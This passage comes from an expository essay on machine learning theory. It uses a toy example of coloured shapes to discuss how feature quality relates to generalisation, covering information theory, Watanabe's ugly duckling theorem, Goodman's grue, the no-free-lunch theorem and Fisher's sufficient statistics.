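# Good Features and Generalisation: What Makes a Representation Good, and Why the Answer Depends on the Task

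## What it means to say that good features make a model generalise

In machine learning, a feature is a property of an input that some function computes, such as the colour of an object in an image. A model generalises when it gives accurate answers on inputs it was not trained on. Researchers often say that a model generalises because it has learned good features. Engineers once designed most features by hand, but deep neural networks, the layered models behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, learn them from data. Much of the theory of deep learning concerns which features these networks learn and why those features help.

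"Good" is harder to define than "feature". A property that is enough to answer one question about an image can be useless for answering another, and researchers disagree about whether any features are good for every question. The disagreement is partly philosophical, about whether things have a best description, and partly mathematical, about how much information a model should keep and in what form.

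### Pictures with a shape, a colour and a position

In a simple example, each picture shows one of 8 shapes, in one of 4 colours, at one of 16 positions. The three properties are independent and the values of each are equally likely, so there are 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 different pictures, each with probability 1/512.

The input is a picture, which a computer receives as a list of numbers. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 numbers (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). An encoder is the function that turns this list into a representation, the collection of features that the model computes for the input. A simple encoder for these pictures might output eight features, one number per shape, with a 1 for the shape that is present and a 0 for the other seven.

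A task is a target to predict, together with a distribution of inputs and a measure of error. "Name the shape" is a task if we add that all 512 pictures are equally likely and that the error is the share of wrong answers. The readout is the rule that turns the representation into an answer. Often it is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, write such a model in one line:

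z(x) = W₁φ₁(x) + W₂φ₂(x) + … + W_Nφ_N(x)

Here x is the input, the φs are the features and the Ws are the weights of the readout. Kernel models, an older family of methods, keep the φs fixed and learn only the Ws. A deep network learns both, and learning the φs is called "feature learning".

Suppose the task is to say whether the shape has corners. With the eight shape features, a weight of 1 on every shape with corners and 0 on the rest gives the right answer every time. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide eight shapes into "yes" and "no", and the same encoder works for all of them with different weights. No weights help with a question about colour, because a red square and a blue square have the same eight feature values.

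### Measuring what a feature tells us

Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy of a variable Y is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A variable with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits of entropy, so shape has 3 bits, colour 2 and position 4. Entropies of independent variables add up, so a whole picture has 9 bits, however many pixels it has.

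Write H(Y|Z) for the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once we know Z. The mutual information between Z and Y is the difference that knowing Z makes:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Let Z be a single feature that indicates whether the shape is among the first four on the list. Knowing Z leaves four candidates, which reduces our uncertainty about the shape from 3 bits to 2, so Z carries 1 bit about shape.

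Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

If X is the picture, Y the target and Z the representation, I(X;Y|Z) is how much more we could learn about the target by going back to the picture. When the task is to name the shape, this is 2 bits for the one-bit feature and zero for the eight shape features. A representation is sufficient for a task when this quantity is zero. I(X;Z|Y) counts the bits in the representation that have nothing to do with the target, and a minimal sufficient representation has as few of those as possible. An encoder that outputs shape and colour has 2 such bits when the task is to name the shape.

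| Representation | Bits about the picture | About shape | About colour | About position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Shape and colour | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Shape | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the shape is among the first four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape number plus colour number, remainder after dividing by 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is correct, although it looks like a mistake. If the shapes are numbered 0 to 7 and the colours 0 to 3, the feature Z is the remainder when the sum of a picture's two numbers is divided by 4. Z alone gives no information about colour or shape, because every colour and every shape is still equally likely whatever the remainder is. But anyone who also knows the shape can subtract its number from Z, modulo 4, and recover the colour exactly, so I(Z;C) = 0 while I(Z;C|S) = 2, with S for shape and C for colour. A feature's usefulness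 therefore depends partly on which other features come with it.

### New inputs, shifted inputs and new tasks

People use "generalise" for at least three different achievements, and a feature can be good for one and bad for another.

In the textbook case, the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the standard definitions in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A model's true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the distribution. Its empirical error is the share of training examples it misclassifies. A learner can calculate only the empirical error, and the problem of generalisation is to know when that error is a guide to the true risk.

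Empirical error can be a very poor guide to accuracy on new pictures. Suppose a learner sees 100 different pictures labelled with their shapes. If it memorises them and guesses at everything else, it is right on a newly drawn picture with probability 100/512 + (412/512 × 1/8), or about 30%. A learner that starts from the eight shape features needs only one labelled example of each shape. A random hundred pictures will almost certainly include all eight shapes, and then the learner is right every time. Both learners have zero empirical error, and the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the features.

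But the inputs often change after training. Researchers commonly assume that this change is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists distribution shift among the questions that the classical theory of approximation, optimisation and generalisation cannot handle, and the pictures show why. Suppose that in the training pictures every triangle is red and nothing else is. A readout can then identify triangles from colour alone, with no errors in training or on new pictures of the same kind. If colour and shape become independent again, the readout classifies every red circle as a triangle and every blue triangle as something else, and it errs on 10 pictures in 32, or 31%. A model that always output "not a triangle" would err on only 12.5%.

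A shift in the inputs can raise a model's error even when all the new inputs are of familiar kinds. *Contextures* (2025), a work on the theory of representation learning, concentrates on subpopulation shift, where the new inputs are a subset of the kinds in the training data. For example, a model that fails only on pictures with the shape in the top left corner has an error of 1/16 over all the pictures, but 100% for a user whose pictures all have the shape there.

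Finally, the task itself may be new. The encoder stays the same, and someone fits a new readout to a new target. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) separates the task distribution, which determines which tasks appear, from each task's own data distribution. The task distribution can shift too. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies models that learn a task from examples in their input, without further training. Its experiments train models on linear relationships from one part of the space of possible tasks and test them on tasks outside it. With a new readout, the shape encoder does perfectly on any new task about shape. On "name the colour" it scores 25%, which is chance, and no amount of labelled data will improve that.

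### When the claim is circular

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, call it a leading hypothesis that networks generalise as well as they do because they adapt their internal representations to find useful patterns. Bhandarkar and Hanin likewise note that feature learning is widely credited for the success of deep networks. But the hypothesis is circular if "good features" just means "the features of a model that generalises", because it then amounts to "the model generalises because it generalises". No evidence could count against that claim, and it doesn't help in choosing between two encoders before the test results are in.

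Göring and colleagues define feature quality by its effect on test error, comparing a trained network with a fixed-feature approximation of the same network. This is a sensible way to measure how much the learned features helped, but it can't also explain why they helped.

Sterkenburg and colleagues identify a problem with how theorists use the word "simplicity" to explain generalisation. Classical learning theory has a theorem that if a class of models has limited capacity to fit arbitrary data, then training error is probably close to true risk. Newer accounts of deep learning say that networks generalise because training picks out a simple model among all those that fit the training data perfectly. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, and they argue that the newer accounts rely on the word "simplicity"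 where the classical account relied on a theorem. "Good features" invites the same mistake, arguably more so, because "good" sounds like an explanation even before anyone has said what it refers to.

According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), theorists commonly justify a choice of inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well) by pointing to earlier cases where it worked. This gives a testable prediction that the bias will work in the next case. But the earlier cases support that prediction only if the next case resembles them in the respects that matter, and this resemblance needs an argument.

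The claim that good features make a model generalise is informative only if we define "good" before the test, using a property we can check without looking at the results. The claim is then that features with this property lead to low test error, which could turn out to be false. Training accuracy is not a suitable standard. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test error was high because there was nothing to learn.

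*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers the right kind of standard. Its guarantees depend on the spectrum of the learned features, which is roughly how many independent directions the features really vary in. When a few directions dominate, the effective dimension is small and the guarantee is tight, even for a very wide or deep network. We can check this on a trained network. But we want low training error as well as a guarantee that test error will be near it. An encoder that gave all 512 pictures the same representation would have no gap between the two errors, but a classifier using it would name the shape correctly only one time in eight on both training and test pictures.

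Bhandarkar and Hanin take the task into account explicitly. They analyse a network without nonlinearities after a single training step, on data that vary more strongly in one direction than in all the others. They prove that the features learned in that step can beat the best ridge regression on fixed features if the special direction is strong enough and lines up well enough with the target, relative to the noise. With one training example for every five input dimensions and a very strong special direction, the squared alignment divided by the noise variance has to exceed about 0.06. If the data have no special direction, or if it is unrelated to the target, the learned features give no advantage. One step in a linear network is a long way from training a modern system, but here the claim that good features explain generalisation comes with conditions for when the features will help, and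 those conditions have to refer to the target.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

A standard for good features also has to specify which quality it measures. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations, and separates four aspects that people tend to conflate when they call a representation "good". An internal state may carry information, that information may be useful, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it.

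Carrying information is the weakest of these. It requires only that the state depend statistically on something in the world. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense, and every row of the table above also meets this requirement.

Whether information is useful depends on the goal. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze. Detailed information about the texture of the walls doesn't help it find its way along the corridors, but becomes useful once the rat needs a good place to climb out. Usefulness also depends on how we describe the task. Texture is irrelevant if the rat's task is to navigate the maze, but may be relevant all along if the task is to find food and water, since leaving the maze is one way to find them. Baker and colleagues concede that thinking of representations as useful or usable does not determine which description of the task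 is right. They also regard a comprehensive theory of collections of tasks as an open problem.

Format concerns what information a readout can extract. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. Suppose an encoder for the pictures outputs shape as a single number from 1 to 8 instead of as eight separate features. The number still carries all 3 bits, but a linear readout can only multiply it by a weight and compare the result with a threshold. This divides the list of shapes at a single point, so the readout can compute the answer to only 16 of the 256 yes–no questions about shape. A more elaborate readout could handle them all. Usability therefore depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues compare the extreme case to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for people with the key.

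The last aspect, actual use, is causal. Brain scans can show that the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, carries information about faces. The evidence that the brain uses this information comes from interventions. Electrical stimulation of the area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

These distinctions matter because different versions of the claim about generalisation depend on different aspects of a representation. Suppose that the training set is again the one in which only triangles are red, and that the encoder outputs both shape and colour in the one-number-per-value format. A linear readout then has access to everything the task requires, but if training puts all the weight on "red", the model still errs on 31% of pictures after the shift. To explain how a particular model behaves on new inputs,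 we therefore need to know which features it uses. We don't need to know this to judge whether its representation can serve a new task with a new readout. As Baker and colleagues point out, reusing a model in another domain requires only that it contain the right information in a usable format, even if the original model never used that information.

### Good features in the surveys of the 2010s

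When representation learning became its own field, researchers surveying it hoped for a standard that would hold across tasks. In a section of *Representation Learning* (2012) called "What makes a representation good?", Bengio, Courville and Vincent list ten general assumptions about the world, such as that nearby inputs usually have similar answers and that only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input. They mainly recommended disentangling the factors behind the data, so that shape, colour and position would each have their own place in the representation, and throwing away as little as practical, because we often can't tell in advance which factors a task will need, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) went further and described disentangling as "almost like pre-solving any possible task relevant to the observed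 data".

Turning the idea of a good representation into a training objective proved difficult. Bengio and colleagues admitted that representation learning lacks the clear objective that classification has, and six years later *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that disentanglement still had no widely accepted formal definition. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of MIT course notes, lists five desirable properties drawn from the survey literature: a good representation is compact, explanatory, disentangled, interpretable and useful for later tasks. The notes acknowledge that these properties can conflict, since a one-bit representation is as compact as possible but explains almost nothing. Usefulness for later tasks also can't be assessed until someone specifies the tasks.

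Some researchers doubted from the start that a task-free standard existed. In a February 2013 blog post, *What is representation learning?*, Grosse (2013) suggested asking which operations a representation supports. A linear classifier needs weighted sums of the features to be meaningful, while a decision tree tests one feature at a time and so needs each feature to be meaningful by itself. The same representation can therefore suit one and not the other. Earlier that month, in *What the hell is representation?*, Nemati (2013) went further and concluded that a representation can be good only with respect to a set of objectives and the resources available.

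## Why objects have no best description apart from a purpose

Nemati's conclusion that a representation is good only relative to some objectives has older counterparts in philosophy. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman and the pattern-recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe argued that a set of objects does not by itself determine which of them are alike, or which of their properties to use for prediction. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved a related result about learning algorithms, the no-free-lunch theorem. Watanabe's theorem gives equal weight to every possible property, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible task. The most serious objections to them concern whether this equal weighting is justified.

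### The ugly duckling theorem

We usually think that two things are alike if they have many properties in common. Watanabe showed in 1969 that this idea has an absurd consequence if we count every property. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Pick any two things that differ in some way. The number of possible predicates (expressions such as "is red") that are true of both is the same whichever two we pick, and so is the number true of only one of them.
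2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. The degree to which two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many belong to just one of them.

If all three are true, every pair of different things is equally similar. A cygnet is then as similar to a duckling as another duckling is, and Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling".

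The first premise is a matter of counting. Take three pictures, a red triangle, a red circle and a blue circle, and ignore position. Each property picks out the class of pictures that have it, and three pictures form 2³ = 8 classes:

| Property | Red triangle | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | no | no | no |
| Triangular | yes | no | no |
| Red and circular | no | yes | no |
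| Blue | no | no | yes |
| Red | yes | yes | no |
| Circular | no | yes | yes |
| Triangular or blue | yes | no | yes |
| Coloured | yes | yes | yes |

The two red pictures share the properties "red" and "coloured", and the two circles share "circular" and "coloured". The red triangle and the blue circle, which seem to have the least in common, also share two properties: "triangular or blue" and "coloured". In every pair, each picture has two properties that the other lacks. If we measure resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two pictures has, it is 2/(2 + 2 + 2) = 1/3 for every pair.

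The same is true for any number n of objects. A class that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such classes whichever two we choose. With all 512 pictures, two red squares in neighbouring positions share 2⁵¹⁰ properties, and so do a red square and a blue circle at opposite corners.

An encoder that output all 2⁵¹² possible yes–no features would discard nothing, but any two pictures would differ on exactly half of the features, so all pictures would be equally far apart. If an encoder instead has just 28 features, one for each shape, colour and position, two pictures that differ only in position disagree on 2 of them, and two with nothing in common disagree on 6. These distances are informative only because someone left out almost all of the possible features.

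### Natural properties and weighted properties

The second premise is the obvious one to reject. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the philosopher David Lewis accepts that if every class of things counts as a property, sharing properties does not make things resemble each other, because perfect duplicates share no more of them than utterly dissimilar things do. But Lewis also recognises an "elite minority" of natural properties. Things that share these do resemble each other, and these properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. Lewis takes the idea from David Armstrong's theory of universals, which excludes candidates such as "golden or wooden" and "owned by Fred". Naturalness comes in degrees, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, most later writers have followed Lewis in holding that some properties are perfectly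 natural.

A defender of natural properties would remove "triangular or blue" from the table. The red triangle and the blue circle would then share one property while the other pairs share two, which is the result we wanted. A rule that justifies the removal is harder to state. We can't exclude a property just because it can be defined using "or", since "red" can be defined as "scarlet or crimson or maroon or...".

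Blumson tries several rules for choosing which properties count, but they fail to distinguish degrees of resemblance. If only properties that something actually has count, every resemblance is 1/3. If only the most specific properties count, one for each complete description, different things have nothing in common, so every resemblance is zero. Armstrong's rule accepts "red and circular" if "red" and "circular" are properties and something has both, but it excludes any "or" of two different properties. Since "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and circular", the rule would exclude "red" unless it is the same property as "red and circular". The same reasoning applies to "circular", so "red" and "circular" must be the same property. In general, no object can have more than one property under this rule, and every resemblance is again zero. Blumson doesn't claim to have refuted every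 theory of natural properties, but these failures suggest that a purely logical rule is unlikely to work.

Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and reject the third premise. Resemblance then depends on shared and unshared properties weighted by their naturalness or importance. For the three pictures, the choice of weights makes all the difference:

| Properties with weight 1 (the rest have 0) | Red triangle and red circle | Red circle and blue circle | Red triangle and blue circle |
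|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red, blue, triangular, circular | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red, blue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangular, circular | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Logic puts some limits on sensible weights. Blumson proposes that "red and circular" should weigh at least as much as "red", and "red or orange" no more than "red". "Red or orange" may still outweigh "yellow or purple", since red and orange things look alike. But these limits leave much open, including whether the weights measure objective naturalness, as Lewis thought, or importance to someone, as Goodman did.

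### Similar in what respect?

Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) attacks the use of similarity to explain anything. If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. If we count shared properties instead, we run into Watanabe's problem that every pair of things shares the same number, which Goodman also gives as 2ⁿ⁻². The remaining option is to name the respect in which two things are similar. But once we have said that two pictures are both red, it adds nothing to say that they are similar in being red. Goodman contrasts this with motion, where adding "relative to the ground" to "the train is moving" completes the statement without making the word "moving" redundant.

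Goodman agrees that weighting properties by importance is better than counting them, but argues that importance varies too much to support any fixed ranking. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about each bag's destination and owner. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red liquid. The first two seem most alike until we learn that the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of dye. For someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike.

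The baggage example also counts against the idea that natural properties are the best ones to use. Armstrong's theory excludes "owned by Fred", yet that is the property Fred needs at the carousel. Even if Lewis is right that some properties are objectively more natural than others, a description in terms of the more natural ones need not be the best for every purpose. Blumson points out that the properties at the top of Lewis's ranking belong to fundamental physics, while everyday objects usually resemble each other in other respects.

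Knowing which pairs of objects are alike is not enough to work out their important properties. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair has a colour in common but no colour appears on all three, so likeness between pairs doesn't determine which groups share a quality. Lewis notes that we can still derive properties from similarity if we start with a more elaborate relation, in which any number of things resemble one another and do not likewise resemble any of certain others. That relation already includes the information that likeness between pairs leaves out.

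Psychologists have replied that Goodman exaggerates how unstable similarity is. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that people have to compare things in particular respects, but argue that context and the act of comparison fix those respects in regular ways. In one experiment they describe, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets than when given no context. In another, young children who were shown an object and asked to find "another one" were more likely to choose something of the same shape if the experimenter called the object a "wug", apparently because they had learned that nouns tend to go with shapes. Novices sort physics problems by their surface features, while experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them. A typical five-year-old says a cloud is like a sponge because both are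 round and fluffy, while a typical adult says both hold water and give it back later.

These findings show that similarity judgements can be predictable without being fixed. They are compatible with Goodman's premises, because in each case something other than the objects (a context, a word, a person's training) determines which properties count. People's ratings of similarity agree fairly well, but Medin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because experimenters and participants already find the same features natural. If so, similarity explains less than it appears to, and we should study what makes those features seem natural.

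### Green and grue

Goodman's better-known argument is about prediction. An object is "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t is still to come, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after t are green, while the second implies that they are blue. If induction means expecting observed patterns to continue, it supports both predictions.

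We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether it does depends on the vocabulary we start from. Suppose we define "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", so that an object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen".

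The same problem arises in machine learning. A learner that has seen 100 pictures labelled with their shapes could adopt the rule "name the right shape for those 100, and the next shape on the list for the other 412". This rule has zero empirical error but gets every new picture wrong. A more realistic example is the training set in which only triangles are red. "Triangular" and "red" fit its labels equally well, and they predict different labels only when the pictures change.

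Goodman called a predicate projectible if its past instances support predictions about new ones. He explained why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not by entrenchment, meaning that people have often used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue". This describes our practice accurately, but it doesn't explain why predictions made with entrenched predicates should come true, or why scientists are sometimes right to abandon an old predicate for a new one. Goodman was content to start from practice, and in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* he suggests that our inductive habits may be the basis for our standards of similarity, not the other way round.

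W. V. Quine offered a reason why the habits work. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes our sense of similarity as something we inherit as animals, and says that insofar as it leads to successful predictions, it is presumably a product of natural selection. As science develops, it replaces these inherited standards with its own. Biologists, for instance, first grouped vertebrates by their spines and later by common ancestry. If Quine is right, it is unsurprising that people project "green". But natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, so the inherited standards suit a particular range of tasks and may work badly on tasks our ancestors never faced.

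Many philosophers want groupings that exist whether or not anyone has a use for them. These are called natural kinds, an idea that Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, traces to Victorian England. Chemical elements are the standard examples, since we can apparently tell them apart by their microscopic structure, but philosophers now question how well chemistry as a whole fits this view (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*). Species are harder to treat as natural kinds, because they evolve and it is unclear when one ends and another begins. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, drops the other requirements and identifies a kind's naturalness with how projectible it is, which we can test by seeing which groupings support successful predictions. This raises the question of which predictions matter, because a grouping that predicts how a substance burns may be little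 help in predicting its price.

Šekrst and Skansi (2022) argue in *Machine learning and essentialism* that in supervised learning, the categories come from the labels that people provide. An image classifier's success therefore shows that the images contain enough information to recover a human classification, but it is not evidence that categories such as "cat" exist in nature. A classifier could also learn any other classification that can be recovered from the images, including an arbitrary one.

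### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this kind of argument to every learner and every task. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of it in the 1990s. A small example shows how it works. There are four pictures, each with a correct label of "yes" or "no": a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. A learner sees that the red square is a "yes" and the red circle is a "no", and has to label the two blue pictures.

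The natural guess is that squares are "yes" and circles are "no". A contrary learner guesses the reverse for the blue pictures, and a third learner answers "no" to anything new. Four sets of correct labels are consistent with what they have seen:

| Correct labels (blue square, blue circle) | Error of the shape learner | Error of the contrary learner | Error of the "no" learner |
|---|---|---|---|
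| yes, yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| no, no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No other learner can do better on average, because any guess about a blue picture is right in exactly two of the four cases. Seeing more pictures doesn't help either. After a learner has seen 100 of the 512 pictures, there are 2⁴¹² possible ways to label the rest, and any guess about an unseen picture is right in half of those labellings.

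*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives another example, in which someone predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A rule that predicts more of the same therefore does no better, on average across the 8 histories, than a rule that predicts a change.

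The theorem concerns only inputs outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends this restriction because it sets aside a learner's ability to reproduce its training data, which is not usually what we want to know. Most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, where a learner can at least improve by remembering the labels it has seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the ugly duckling theorem as a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems. Each class of pictures defines a yes–no task, deciding whether a given picture belongs to it. By Watanabe's count, any two pictures get the same answer in exactly half of all such tasks. So if every task is equally likely, knowing the answer for one picture tells us nothing about the answer for another, however alike they look.

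### Is the uniform average reasonable?

Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. By that reasoning, cross-validation, the standard method of choosing the model that does best on data held back from training, is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst. This conclusion depends entirely on treating all possible labellings as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early criticism by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that by definition nobody can learn anything in such a world. Assuming a uniform distribution is not neutral, because it amounts to complete confidence that the examples we have seen are irrelevant to the ones we haven't. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates the point with a Bayesian statistician who tries to avoid inductive bias by giving all possible functions the same prior probability,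 and as a result cannot generalise.

Wolpert replied that real tasks may not follow a uniform distribution, but that without evidence a departure from it could as easily favour one algorithm as another, so those who trust an algorithm have to show that the departure favours theirs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof lies with Wolpert, who needs the uniform distribution to conclude that all algorithms are equivalent and so should justify it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the objective probability of a learning situation, as if tasks were drawn from an urn. I find no gap in their argument, but it defeats only the claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

 

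A weaker theorem needs no assumption about how likely the tasks are. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In the textbook version, the first algorithm's expected error is above 1/4 and the second's is zero, even when the training sample covers up to half of the possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) addresses the complaint that this version relies on inputs being spread evenly, which real inputs seldom are. It shows that the original theorem no longer applies when the inputs are concentrated enough, but also proves a counterpart for uneven distributions.

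Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker theorem but argue that it isn't a serious problem, because most standard algorithms need a model as well as data. The model is a set of candidate rules, or a prior over them, which the user supplies for the problem at hand. Learning theory can then guarantee that, given enough data, the candidate with the lowest training error will do nearly as well as the best candidate available. There is no such guarantee for the candidate with the highest training error. So some methods are better than others relative to a model. The choice of model still needs a justification, which will rest on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have ended this regress, but assumptions about a particular problem are easier to examine than a general assumption that nature is uniform.

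*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general claim about real tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all labellings in the uniform average are incompressible. For 512 random yes–no labels, the chance that a program at least 100 bits shorter than the labels could produce them is at most 2⁻⁹⁹. But a program given the pictures can produce the labels for a question about shape using a routine for recognising shapes and just 8 more bits to specify which shapes count as "yes".

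Real datasets resemble the shape questions. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several image and spreadsheet datasets, and most compressed far more than random labels could. They also rearranged spreadsheet data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, as images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still generalised, although the data had no spatial structure. Language models were also biased towards simple patterns, even before training. One broad bias towards simplicity can therefore work across many kinds of task, which is hard to reconcile with the common reading of the no-free-lunch theorem that every problem needs its own specialised learner.

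Their mathematical guarantee shows what simplicity contributes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

true risk ≤ empirical error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier, in a code that marks where each program ends. For a 1,000-bit classifier, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true risk is at most 8.3 percentage points above the training error. This seems to be just the kind of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues could not find, one that connects the simplicity of a single model to generalisation. But Goldblum and colleagues derive it from a more general bound that holds for any prior over classifiers, provided that we choose the prior before seeing the data. A prior that favoured grue-like rules would give equally tight guarantees for those rules. The difference is that grue-like rules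 would rarely fit real training data, so their guarantees would be of little use. Simple rules often do fit, and this is a fact about the world.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for a small dataset that amount can reverse a ranking, and a language with "grue" as a basic term makes the grue hypothesis short. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. They add that if we infer from the success of machine learning that the world is simple, we can't then use the world's simplicity to explain that success. The compression results are still strong evidence against the uniform average, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular list of features, since many different lists would make the same datasets compressible.

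### What a weighting of tasks settles

The link between classes and tasks lets us say precisely how a purpose determines similarity. We can score the similarity of two pictures by the share of tasks on which they get the same answer, weighting each task by how much we care about it. If we weight all 2⁵¹² yes–no tasks equally, any two different pictures score 1/2. If we give equal weight to the 256 questions about shape and none to the rest, two pictures of the same shape score 1 and two of different shapes score 1/2. If we split the weight equally between questions about shape and questions about colour, a red square and a blue square score 3/4. The weights determine both which pictures are similar and which features are useful, and we can change the weights without changing the pictures.

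Together, the three arguments show that some such weighting is necessary. Neither logic nor a count of properties will supply one, and a learner without one has no reason to prefer any prediction about a new case to its opposite. Some weightings are still more reasonable than others. The uniform weighting is itself a choice, and a bad one for anybody who expects to learn from experience. Real labels are compressible, which is evidence against it, and a passenger waiting for a suitcase has good reason to give weight to who owns it and no reason to give weight to whether it is "triangular or blue".

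Lewis could also be right that some properties are more natural than others, independently of anyone's interests, and researchers have tried to find such features in the structure of data. But even if we could rank properties by naturalness, we couldn't judge how useful a description is without knowing the task, or at least having some idea of how likely different tasks are.

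## Good features for a named task: keep what it needs and nothing else

Once someone names a task, we can say which features are good for it before training a model or looking at test results. The standard answer is a minimal sufficient representation, which keeps all the information the input contains about the target and as little else as possible. The idea of sufficiency comes from statistics and is about a century old.

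### Fisher's sufficient statistics

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistics as reducing data, which means replacing a mass of numbers too large for anyone to take in with a few that contain, ideally, all the relevant information in the original. Fisher called a statistic (a quantity calculated from a sample) sufficient for an unknown parameter if no other statistic from the same sample would add any information about that parameter. According to *Sufficient Statistics*, an annotated bibliography, Fisher had apparently noticed the property in 1920 without naming it.

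Suppose we toss a coin ten times to estimate its bias. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences but only eleven possible numbers of heads. Three heads can occur in 120 different orders, all equally likely whatever the bias. Once we know the number of heads, the order adds no information about the bias, so the number of heads is sufficient. If we want to know whether the bias drifted during the ten tosses, we also need the order.

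Fisher's own example of waste compares two ways to estimate the standard deviation of a bell-shaped population. One uses the average size of the deviations from the mean, and the other uses the average of their squares. Both give the right answer if we measure the whole population. But with a sample, the first method needs about 14% more observations to match the precision of the second, which uses all the relevant information. Fisher also noticed that relevance depends on the question. In tables of smallpox recoveries, one school of statisticians treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant and others dismissed it, so their results differed.

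### Sufficient and minimal representations

In machine learning, the input X takes the place of Fisher's sample, the representation Z takes the place of the statistic, and the target Y takes the place of the parameter. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call Z sufficient for Y if

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

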